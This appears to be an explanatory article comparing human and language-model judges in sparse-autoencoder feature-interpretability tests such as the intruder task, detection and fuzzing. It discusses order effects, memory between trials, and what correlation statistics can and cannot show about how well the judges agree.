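# Human and language-model judges of feature interpretability: order effects, memory between trials, and randomisation

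## What are judges asked to do in a feature-interpretability test?

A feature-interpretability test measures whether a person can understand what one part of a neural network, called a feature, responds to. The tester picks a feature, collects inputs that activate it and inputs that do not, and asks a judge, either a person or a language model, to tell them apart. If the judge does much better than guessing, that is evidence that the feature is interpretable. Language models now do most of the judging, and researchers check them against a smaller set of scores from people, known as the human baseline.

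Human and language-model judges often work under different conditions. A person answers dozens of questions in a row and remembers some of the earlier ones, while a model can be given each question with no memory of the others. A difference between their scores may therefore come mostly from question order and memory rather than from the feature.

### Features, latents and deciles

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Early interpretability work studied single neurons, each of which is one entry in such a list. Most neurons turned out to be "polysemantic", meaning that a single neuron activates in largely unrelated contexts (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*).

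A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder maps the activations x to a longer list h that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from h. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic design as h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt x and large totals in h, so the network learns to use few entries at a time. Each entry of h is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent tracks one concept. Some of the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied have 131,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 are above zero on a typical token.

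To find out what a latent tracks, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where the latent rises above zero. A short passage where this happens at least once is an activating example, and one where the latent stays at zero throughout is a non-activating example. Researchers sort the activating examples by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, called activation deciles. Testers sample from all ten because the strongest examples tend to show the clearest pattern, and a test that used only those would make the latent seem more interpretable than it is.

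### The intruder task

The intruder task began with topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether those themes meant anything to people. Participants saw the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in shuffled order, and picked the word that did not belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick apple at once. In car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, there is no good reason to pick any particular word, so people's answers vary.

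Chang and colleagues drew each intruder from words with a low probability in the topic being tested but a high probability in another topic, so that people could not spot it just because it was rare. Eight people judged each set, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. Guessing would find it one time in six. Topic models that predicted unseen text better, as measured by the standard statistics, often had topics that people found harder to interpret.

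*Word Equations* (2020) extended the test from topics to sparse word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, most of them zero. People saw the four words that scored highest on one dimension of the list and one word from the bottom half of that dimension, in random order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced the single words with 32-token passages, since many latents activate on several neighbouring tokens or depend on the surrounding context.

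An invented trial shows how their version works. Suppose a latent activates on words for leaving a job. The tester picks a decile at random, draws four activating examples from it, and adds one passage that activates other latents but not this one. The judge sees the five passages in a numbered list and must identify the intruder. Real prompts mark the activating tokens with double angle brackets, but these shortened passages use bold instead.

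1. After eleven years as chair she **stepped down** in March, and the board
2. the coach **resigned** on Sunday, hours after the club's fourth defeat
3. stir the flour into the cold **water** until no lumps remain
4. he **quit** the bank to open a bakery with his sister
5. two ministers have **handed in** their notice since the vote

The intruder is passage 3. Nothing in it activates the latent, so the tester marks random tokens as decoys, as many as the activating passages have marked on average, rounded down. Counting each word as one token, the other four passages contain six marked tokens, an average of 1.5, so the intruder gets one. Without the decoy, a judge could find the intruder by looking for the passage with no marks. The marks also give judges information that a passage's topic does not. Passages 3 and 4 both touch on baking, so a judge who ignored the marks might pair them.

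A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy over many such trials from different deciles, so a latent scores 75% if the judge finds the intruder in 9 of 12 trials. Paulo and Belrose treat a latent that scores 20% or below as uninterpretable.

A low score can have other causes, such as a tight limit on the length of the judge's output. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same one-in-five format on a model that predicts protein structure, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. On the same 20 latents, each of which plainly tracks one amino acid, the judge scored 0.17 when it could write only 16 tokens of output and 0.97 when it could write 512.

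A high intruder score shows that the activating examples share something recognisable, but the similarity may be quite shallow. Over 5,640 trials in the same study, a crude rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted scored 0.363, slightly above the language model's 0.343. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that match the activating examples on the obvious property, so that the judge has to look for another one.

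### Choosing between two images

For networks that process images, the usual test is a two-alternative forced choice. The judge sees reference images that show what the feature responds to and two query images, only one of which strongly activates it. The judge then picks the query image that should activate the feature, and a random guess would be correct 50% of the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran an early version with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants scored close to chance when they saw no reference images and 92% when the references were natural photographs. This comparison rules out the possibility that people were picking the more striking of the two pictures. Participants also stated their confidence, and after every trial they learned which image had been correct.

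*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the design to 767 units (single channels or neurons) in nine networks. Each trial showed nine strongly activating references on one side of the screen and nine weakly activating ones on the other. Choosing query images with less extreme activations made the test harder, and scores fell sharply. A percentage score from this test therefore means little unless readers also know how difficult the queries were.

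### Tests that start from an explanation

In the intruder task and the image test, the judge works from examples alone. In most automated pipelines, a language model first reads some activating examples and writes a short explanation of the feature, and a judge then uses the explanation to predict what the feature does on new text. The score therefore depends on the explanation as well as the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind several of these methods, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow. Either would lower the feature's score even though its behaviour is regular.

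In detection, the judge reads the explanation and some unmarked passages, and says whether the feature activates anywhere in each passage. For the invented latent, the explanation might be "verbs for leaving a job", and the judge should answer yes to passages 1, 2, 4 and 5. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. When they paired features with randomly chosen explanations, the median score was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

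A judge's score on a detection test depends partly on how many of the passages activate the latent. In the version *SAEBench* uses, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, the judge sees 14 unmarked passages and lists the numbers of those it expects to activate the latent. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classified correctly. If only four activated the latent, a judge who answered "none" every time would score 10 out of 14, or 71%. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that when a feature is so rare that a random sample contains no activating passage, any explanation can earn a perfect score.

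Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The judge sees the explanation and passages with marked tokens, and says whether each passage is marked correctly. For the invented latent, "He **quit** the bank" is marked correctly and "he quit the **bank**" is not. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%. The same explanation can get very different scores on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on linking verbs such as "is", whose explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation identified the kind of word well enough, but gave too little information about the contexts in which the feature activates.

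Simulation is the most demanding task. The judge reads the explanation and predicts an activation strength for every token in a passage, such as a high number on "resigned" and zero on everything else in passage 2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation as a way to score explanations of neurons. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated, as they would be if the judge guessed. Predicting half the true strength for every token would still score 1. One feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the judge had to work out exactly which parts of each address would activate it.

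Zhang and Wang's own test falls between simulation and the yes-or-no tests. The judge sees the explanation and three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and must rank the passages by activation strength. Only a fully correct order counts, and random guessing gets it right one time in six. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and, for each, a false explanation that swapped high and medium activation. The true explanation scored higher than the false one in all 80 cases on the ranking test, but in at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. This is expected, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't indicate activation strength.

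### Direct rating

The oldest method is to ask judges for a rating. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the convention for topic models, in which people read the top words of a topic and rate its quality on a three-point scale. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well an explanation fitted a passage, from "not related to the text" up to a full description of the activation. Language models also give ratings. In *fmxcoders* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reads a latent's top tokens and returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the tokens share a meaning and one for how far they share only a surface pattern.

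A rating has no correct answer, so there is no score to expect from guessing. Random ratings look much like any others, and the tester can detect them only by comparing them with other judges' ratings or with results from a test that has correct answers. The question also doesn't define what a 2 means, so judges have to supply their own standard.

### Why people set the standard and models do the work

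Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a human can intuitively understand its meaning and so separate activating from non-activating examples. Under this definition, human judgement is the "gold standard", and a language model is a valid judge only to the extent that its scores track people's. Zimmermann and colleagues also treat interpretability as a "human-centric" attribute. If a latent followed a regular rule that no person could see, a model might detect the rule and score well, but by Paulo and Belrose's definition the latent would still be uninterpretable and the model's score would be an error. In practice, the models they tested mostly scored latents lower than people did.

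Researchers moved away from human judges because of cost. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small and by then old language model. The image study by Zimmermann and colleagues needed more than 1,900 participants for 767 units, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the study's cost at $12,000, or about $16 per unit. At that rate, judging an autoencoder with 131,000 latents would cost about $2 million. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 features, or under $800 for the same autoencoder. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. In topic modelling, too, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) lists the cost of human annotation among the main obstacles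 to word intrusion.

The usual compromise is to have people judge a small sample and a model judge the rest. *C²R* (2026), for instance, checked GPT-5-mini against human annotators, then had it predict activations on 15 unseen passages for each of 128 latents per autoencoder. A bias in the small human sample then affects the decision to trust the model on the rest.

### Trials, sessions and the two kinds of order

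The five passages about resignations and flour, plus the question of which does not belong, make up one trial. A session is the sequence of trials that one person answers. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, each session had at least five practice trials followed by 40 real ones, with five very easy "catch" trials mixed in to identify people who were not paying attention.

A language model sees earlier trials only if the tester includes them in its context. Paulo and Belrose gave their models each trial in a fresh context containing only the instructions, a few worked examples and that trial. They did the human judging themselves, and noted that they could not separate their own trials in this way.

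Suppose the next trial concerns the same latent but draws on its weakest decile. The marked words are now "left", "last", "moving" and "former", and the intruder is a passage about the **second** floor of a museum. A newcomer might hesitate, since "last" and "second" look like a pair. A person who has just seen the resignations is already looking for people leaving jobs and quickly identifies the museum passage as the intruder. This is carry-over, in which an earlier trial changes the answer to a later one. It can also lead to mistakes if the person came away from the earlier trial with a wrong theory, such as "news about organisations". The person's exposure number for this latent, the count of trials on it so far including the present one, is now 2. If the weak trial had come first, the same person would have judged it without having seen the other examples, and the latent might have received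 a different score from the same material.

Zimmermann and colleagues prevented judges from using their memory of a unit from earlier trials by never showing a unit twice in one session and by barring workers from taking part again. Paulo and Belrose could not avoid repeats because they wanted 10 to 20 human answers for each latent. They chose the latent for each trial at random, so that trials on the same latent rarely followed each other, and kept the decile hidden.

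Carry-over can also affect model judges when the tester puts several items, called a batch, into one prompt. If a detection prompt contains the explanation "verbs for leaving a job" and all five passages, the judge gives five verdicts, and its verdict on passage 1 can affect its verdict on passage 4. Paulo and colleagues batch their detection and fuzzing items this way. An intruder trial also contains five passages but asks only one question about them, so one intruder trial in a fresh context is not a batch.

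Order within a trial is the arrangement of the options, such as whether the passage about flour comes first or third. A judge who tends to choose the first option regardless of its content has a position bias, which both people and models can have. Order between trials is the sequence of questions, such as whether the question about resignations comes before the one about the museum. A person in a session always sees trials in some order, but a model that gets each trial in a fresh context does not. In a detection batch, the order of the passages on the page is also the order of the questions, so shuffling the passages changes both.

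## How closely do people and language models agree when they judge features?

Paulo and Belrose made the most direct comparison by giving people and language models the same intruder task on the same latents. The best models ranked the latents in much the same order as people, but people mostly scored higher. Other studies also report substantial agreement, with one clear exception, but in most of them the people and the models did somewhat different tasks.

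### The same task for people and models

Paulo and Belrose trained four sparse autoencoders, each on a different layer of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They took about 14 latents from each autoencoder, 56 in total, and did the human judging themselves. Latents typically got 10 to 20 human trials, though some got as few as 8.

The main model judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It completed 50 trials per latent according to the paper's text and 100 according to the table captions, which may reflect two separate runs. Either way, the model's scores are steadier than the human ones, because one lucky guess raises a latent's score by nearly 7 points with 15 trials but by only 2 with 50.

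People could pick out the intruder for most latents, even though they were not told what the latents were supposed to mean. They found it in 65% of trials, where guessing would give 20%, and in 78% of trials when the passages came from the highest activation decile. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rankings, to compare people with Claude. The correlation was 0.85, where 1 means that two judges ranked the latents in the same order and about 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. They also sorted the latents into five bands of 20 points each, and people tended to put a latent in the same band as Claude or a higher one.

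They then ran four other models on the same latents and compared the scores using Pearson correlation. Gemini Flash 2.0 correlated with the human scores at 0.83, almost level with Claude's 0.84. QwQ 32B and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.78 and 0.77, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.64. The models other than Llama 3.1 8B correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, a little higher than with people. This could mean that models share tendencies that people lack, or just that the human scores are noisier, since they come from far fewer trials.

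Paulo and Belrose also checked whether people agree with each other by having two people judge 40 latents, with only three to five trials on each. Their scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The gap between 0.86 and 0.69 is weak evidence of a real difference because there were so few trials. With four trials, a latent can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could shift the correlation a good deal.

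The agreement between the two people doesn't show whether memory affected their scores either. Both could remember earlier trials, so if memory helped one of them, it probably helped the other.

### Why people may have scored higher

Paulo and Belrose regard the higher human scores as good news, because a model that often relied on patterns no person could see should outscore people on at least some latents. In their results, people mostly scored higher.

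Memory is another possible explanation, as Paulo and Belrose's caveat about fresh contexts implies. Only the people could remember earlier trials, and drawing latents at random spaced out the trials on each latent but didn't stop latents from recurring. If one person answered all 15 trials on a latent, 14 of those answers came after an earlier trial on it. If two people split the trials, 13 answers came after a trial the same person had seen on that latent. Each trial shows four activating passages, so by the fifteenth trial a single judge could have read 56 other passages that activate the latent, while the model had only the four in the current trial.

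If memory did raise the human scores, it could hide what Paulo and Belrose hoped to rule out, which is that some latents follow rules that a model can detect but people find hard to see. Suppose that, for one such latent, a person with no memory of earlier trials finds the intruder 50% of the time, a model that has detected the rule finds it 60% of the time, and a person who remembers earlier trials finds it 70% of the time. With these invented numbers, people would score 10 points higher than the model, even though the model had detected a rule that people miss in a single trial.

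Memory of earlier trials could also have lowered the human scores, if people formed a wrong theory of a latent early on and stuck to it. In that case, people would have beaten the models by even more without that memory.

The gap may have other causes. The human judges had designed the task and knew, for example, that the marks in an intruder fall on random tokens. Someone new to the task might not think to look for marks that seem arbitrary. The model's ability also matters a lot, as Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder in only 27% of trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a current one might close some or all of the gap.

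The study can't separate these explanations. Every human score mixes answers from people's first trial on a latent with answers from later ones, and Paulo and Belrose don't report the two separately. They also don't state Claude's average accuracy, so it is unclear how large the human lead was. The comparison needs either people who see each latent only once or a model that is shown its earlier trials.

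### Why agreeing on the ranking is not enough

It's tempting to read a correlation of 0.85 as "the model is about as good as a person", but a correlation doesn't measure that. Suppose that a person and a model judge the same four latents and get these invented scores:

| Latent | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 35% |
| D | 30% | 15% |

The rankings are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1, because the model's score is always 15 points lower than the person's. The two judges still disagree about whether to keep latent D, because the model's score for it is below the 20% cut-off and the person's is not.

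Llama 3.1 8B is a real example of the same problem. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.64, but its accuracy was 27%, barely better than guessing, while people averaged 65%. A tester who saw only the correlation might think the model was a passable judge, but anyone who used it to count interpretable latents would conclude there were hardly any.

A model that scores every latent 15 points too low will still correctly rank two autoencoders by how interpretable their latents are, but it will underestimate the share of latents that people can understand.

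This also limits what we can learn about memory from the correlation. If remembering earlier trials raised every latent's human score by 10 points, the correlation with Claude would stay the same. A more realistic effect would be uneven, since people can't improve on a latent they already judge perfectly, but it could still leave most of the ranking intact. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore compatible with no memory effect or with a fairly large one.

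### When people and models do different tasks

Agreement falls when the model does a different task from the person. Paulo and Belrose also scored their 56 latents with fuzzing and detection, in which a model works from a written explanation, and compared the results with the human intruder scores. They added a low-compute method called example embedding scoring, in which a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers. A latent scores well if the lists for its activating passages are closer to each other than to the lists for non-activating ones.

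| Model-run test | Correlation with people's intruder scores | Correlation with the model's intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder task | 0.84 | – |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 |

In the right-hand column, which involves no people, a model's intruder scores correlate at only 0.59 with detection scores, so most of the drop from 0.84 to 0.50 seems to come from changing the task. Replacing the person with a model makes a much smaller difference. A low correlation between a human baseline and a detection score is therefore weak evidence that the model is a bad judge.

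The earlier comparison by Paulo and colleagues has this difficulty throughout, because people rated how well an explanation described the activation in a passage, while the model used the explanation to sort passages. They collected human ratings of 81 explanations in 700 contexts and averaged at least five ratings to get a score for each feature. The human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two methods that take less compute had much lower correlations. One measured how much an explanation helped a model predict the text of a passage (0.34), and the other measured the similarity between the explanation and the passage (0.32).

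A person's rating of an explanation and a model's detection score can disagree even if both judges do their jobs well. If a latent activates on words for leaving a job and the explanation is "text about work", a person would probably call the explanation vague and give it a 2 out of 4. A model could still use it to distinguish texts about resigning from recipes, so the explanation would get a high detection score.

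Paulo and Belrose found 0.85, which is higher than any of these figures, but they acknowledge that people in the earlier study weren't doing exactly the same task. So the increase doesn't show that models became better judges between the two studies.

A model that judges well on one task may also be unreliable on a variant of it. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of the intruder task in which all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four passages came from the highest. With a strong intruder among weak passages, accuracy fell to around 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so something was leading the model to the wrong passages. The study had no human baseline, so we can't tell whether people would make the same mistake.

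### Three checks from 2026

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, compared GPT-5-mini with three people they recruited at their university, all with high-school-level English. For each of 30 latents, each person read 15 activating examples, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. Each person made 450 predictions.

The three people each made 450 predictions and disagreed with the model on 10, 15 and 11 of them, an average agreement of 97.3%. This is far above the roughly 61% expected by chance if two judges each picked 4 of the 15 passages at random.

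Agreement was much weaker when measured by the Pearson correlation between human and model scores, which averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. This is consistent with the high match rate because the latents from these autoencoders scored about 0.92 on average, which left little room for their scores to differ. Changing a single prediction moves a latent's score by nearly 7 percentage points, so a few disagreements can reorder the latents. The correlation also depends on which latents the disagreements affect, since the people with 10 and 11 disagreements had correlations of 0.74 and 0.86 respectively.

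The match rate is more useful than a correlation for assessing whether two judges are equally accurate, because it limits how far apart their accuracies can be. No correlation does this, however high. If two judges give the same yes-or-no answer on 97.3% of passages, their accuracies can differ by at most 2.7 percentage points.

In Jin and colleagues' study, the people had more information than the model judge when they made their predictions. One model call wrote the explanation and another made the predictions, and the second call was given only the explanation and the new passages. The people did both steps, so they could remember the 15 activating examples while predicting. The latents were easy, so the extra information may not have mattered much.

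Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rate descriptions of how 40 features connect their inputs to the model's outputs. A feature might, for instance, activate on words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". The model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the same descriptions on a five-point scale. Its ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings, which correlated with each other at 0.87.

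If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, the model agreed with one researcher on 38 of the 40 features and with the other on 37. The two researchers also agreed with each other on 37. On this measure, the model agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers agreed less often, 70% of the time, when they had to say whether a feature's outputs kept the meaning of its inputs, shifted it or had no clear connection to it.

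The choice of features probably made the correlations higher than they would be in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues picked the 40 features to cover low, middle and high scores, and judges agree more easily on a ranking that includes obvious failures and successes. When they had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rescore descriptions from all 250 features in their main experiment, its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.65 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Most of those features had ended up with good descriptions, so the differences to rank were smaller.

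*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) is the exception to the pattern of good agreement. The researchers looked for features that control personality traits in a model's writing, such as extraversion. To test a feature, they raised or lowered its strength and collected the model's answers to open-ended questions. A judge then decided whether the answers showed a clear shift in the trait. Three psychologists judged 723 candidate features separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged the same candidates.

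The psychologists accepted 138 features and the model accepted 286, with 103 in common. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model found 75% of the features that the psychologists had accepted. But only 36% of the features that the model accepted were ones that the psychologists had also accepted. Both figures come from the same counts:

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
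| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The psychologists and the model agreed on 505 of the 723 features, or 70%. Since both rejected most candidates, they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and here it is about 0.31. Among the psychologists, before any discussion, a version of kappa for three judges averaged 0.74. The model was also more lenient than the psychologists, although its instructions told it to be conservative and to reject a feature if unsure.

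This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's finding that people score higher, because a higher score in the intruder task means more correct answers, while accepting more features in Zhang and colleagues' study only means applying a looser standard. Zhang and colleagues' task was also further from the usual tests, since it concerned what a feature does to a model's writing rather than which inputs activate it. Still, their study shows that a model can be a poor substitute for people on one kind of feature judgement even though other models do well on another.

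### What the studies report about order and memory

These studies differ in how often a person returned to the same feature and in how much the model judge could see at once. Both differences affect what the judges could carry over from one trial to the next.

| Study | Human answers | Did people return to a feature? | What the model saw in one prompt | Order of features for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
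| Paulo and Belrose | About 10 to 20 trials on each of 56 latents | Yes, at intervals | One trial | Random |
| Paulo and colleagues | 700 contexts, 81 explanations | Possibly, with at least five contexts per feature | Five passages, in fuzzing and detection | Not given with the results |
| Jin and colleagues | 450 predictions per person | No, all 15 passages came together | 15 passages | Not given |
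| Liu and colleagues | 40 features per person | No | One feature's description and evidence | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 723 features per person | No | One feature's outputs at several strengths | Not given |

Only Paulo and Belrose discuss memory as a difference between their human and model judges. They had the most reason to, because their human judges saw the same latents repeatedly. In the three studies from 2026, nobody judged the same feature twice, so nobody could learn about a feature from an earlier trial.

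Seeing each feature only once doesn't remove every kind of carry-over. A person who has just read three very poor descriptions may rate a mediocre fourth too generously, and a psychologist may apply a different standard to the 700th candidate than to the 7th. If everyone saw the features in the same order, these shifts could increase agreement between people, because the same features would be rated too high or too low each time. None of the accounts of the human judging breaks down the results by position in the sequence, so we can't tell how much this happened.

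Seeing the model's answer first can also influence people's judgements. Liu and colleagues prevented this by hiding the model's scores from both researchers, and they also hid each researcher's ratings from the other. Zhang and colleagues had the psychologists and the model judge the 723 candidates independently, but in their final workflow a psychologist checks the model's labels. This saves a lot of work, but someone who sees "accepted" next to a borderline feature may be more inclined to accept it, so labels produced this way can't serve as an independent human baseline for the same model.

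## What does a person carry over from one trial to the next?

A person who answers dozens of trials in a row remembers features they have already seen, gets better at the task, and eventually gets tired. Memory and practice would usually raise an interpretability score, and fatigue would lower it. Recent items and answers also influence the next answer, and can push it in either direction.

No published study appears to have measured any of these changes in a feature test. Researchers who run such tests usually try to prevent order effects instead. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, the researchers shuffled all the word-intrusion items beforehand for this reason, but shuffling doesn't show how large the effects would have been. Research on annotation, in which people label texts to train or test AI systems, often leaves out order too. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label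 offensive language differently, lists item order among the influences it does not account for.

The measurements in this section come from people who judged circles, tweets, translations and the output of an image classifier. They suggest that order effects are real but often small. They provide little evidence about memory of a particular feature, because none of the tasks had people return repeatedly to the same hidden pattern.

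### Telling the four changes apart

Each kind of change should leave its own pattern in the answers:

| What changes | Likely effect on an intruder score | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a feature | Up, unless the person has settled on a wrong theory | Accuracy rises with exposure number and drops back when a new feature appears |
| Skill at the task | Up | Accuracy rises with trial number, even on features the person has never seen |
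| Pull of recent items and answers | None or slightly down | Answers depend on the previous item or answer, even after allowing for the correct answer |
| Fatigue | Down, towards guessing | Accuracy falls late in the session on new and familiar features alike, and recovers after a break |

In practice these patterns overlap. Skill and fatigue both depend on how many trials a person has done, so their effects can cancel out and leave accuracy flat across a session.

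Memory and skill are also hard to separate. Suppose one person judges 56 latents 15 times each, and a computer picks the latent for every trial at random. After 200 of the 840 trials, that person will probably have seen all but one or two of the latents. Nearly all the first encounters therefore happen while the person is fairly new to the task, and nearly all the fifteenth encounters happen after hundreds of trials. If accuracy is higher on fifteenth encounters, the cause could be either memory or general practice.

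### Memory of a particular feature

Memory can help even without feedback, because each intruder trial shows four activating passages and the person can look for the same theme when that feature comes back. Borowski and colleagues gave feedback after every trial to help participants perform as well as possible. Such feedback would speed up learning about repeated features by quickly correcting wrong theories.

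A person can use what they remember about a latent only if they recognise it when it returns. With 56 latents in random order, an average of 55 other trials separate two trials on the same latent. After that many trials, someone might easily recognise a latent for resignations, but not one for commas in a certain kind of clause.

An invented example gives a sense of how much memory could matter. Suppose that a person's accuracy on a latent at exposure number k is

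accuracy = 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8^(k−1)

On the first trial with a latent (k = 1), accuracy is 0.50. Each further trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.80, so accuracy is 0.56 on the second trial and 0.61 on the third. The latent's score is the average accuracy over all n trials, or 0.8 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^n) / (0.2 × n).

| Trials by the same person | Accuracy on the last trial | Score (average of all trials) | Gain over first sight |
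|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

After 15 trials the latent scores 0.70, although a newcomer would find the intruder only half the time. A model that was as good as this person on the first trial, but saw every trial in a fresh context, would score 0.50 and appear 20 points worse.

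The number of trials also matters when testers compare latents. In the human baseline that Paulo and Belrose collected, some latents got 8 trials and others as many as 20. Under this formula, if one person had judged all the trials, two identical latents would score 0.64 with 8 trials and 0.73 with 20.

The gain would also differ between latents. If people judge a latent correctly 95% of the time on first sight, their accuracy can rise by at most 5 points. Accuracy on a latent with no pattern to learn stays at 20% however often it returns. Accuracy can rise most on latents with a regular pattern that isn't obvious at first.

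The ranking of latents can change if people improve more on some than on others. Suppose that a second latent starts at 0.60 and levels off at 0.65, with the same rate of learning. It is easier at first than the latent in the table, which starts at 0.50, but over 15 trials it averages only 0.63, 7 points lower. Both scores are valid, but the initial score measures how easily people grasp a latent from four examples, while the average also reflects how well they learn it from dozens.

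The numbers in this example are made up, and the true gain could be close to zero. The formula leaves out forgetting, which random order makes more likely, and it assumes that people learn something useful from every trial. Someone who forms a wrong theory could instead become less accurate with more trials.

The experiment in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) has a design that could help to measure carry-over between related features. In it, 191 people chose which of two images a network would favour. Each person did 57 trials in random order, covering 19 classes of image in each of three networks, so they saw every class three times, with a different photograph each time. If accuracy rose from the first time to the third by more than practice alone would explain, people would be carrying over what they had learned about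 a class. This measure would be indirect, since the three trials concern three different networks rather than one feature.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Both recognised some of the content, such as a news story about a house fire, but neither remembered the scores they had given.

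Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. This probably understates how consistent they were, because Gailit and colleagues had mostly chosen texts on which the original raters disagreed sharply, and unusual scores tend to be less extreme the second time. Still, people can recognise an item without remembering their answer, and in an intruder task, recognising the theme would be enough to help.

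### Skill at the task

People also learn things that apply to every latent. In the intruder task, they might learn to read the marked words before the rest of the passage, or notice that the marks in one passage often look arbitrary. This raises scores later in the session, so latents shown early look less interpretable than they would have later.

In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time annotators needed per tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. People can get faster without getting more accurate, but if accuracy follows a similar course, the five or six practice trials in the image experiments may be too few for people to finish learning the task, though choosing between two images may be easier to learn than labelling tweets.

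Knowing about neural networks doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and lay participants, but their experiment had only 23 participants and could have missed a modest advantage. It also compared people with different backgrounds rather than the same people before and after practice.

Paulo and Belrose designed the intruder task, so they may have had little left to learn about it. If so, their skill would have raised their scores from the first trial onwards, and comparing early trials with late ones wouldn't reveal the effect.

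### The pull of recent items and answers

Recent items can affect a judgement in several ways. In a contrast effect, a poor item makes the next one look better. In assimilation, an item's score moves closer to the previous item's score. People may also avoid streaks, because they expect a "yes" to be due after several "no" answers. Psychologists call this expectation the gambler's fallacy when the items are independent.

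Ratings are especially prone to these effects, because a judge with no fixed standard has to build one from the items seen so far. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this by showing online workers circles of different sizes, one at a time. The workers placed each circle in one of ten bands by its size relative to the whole set, and they couldn't change earlier answers.

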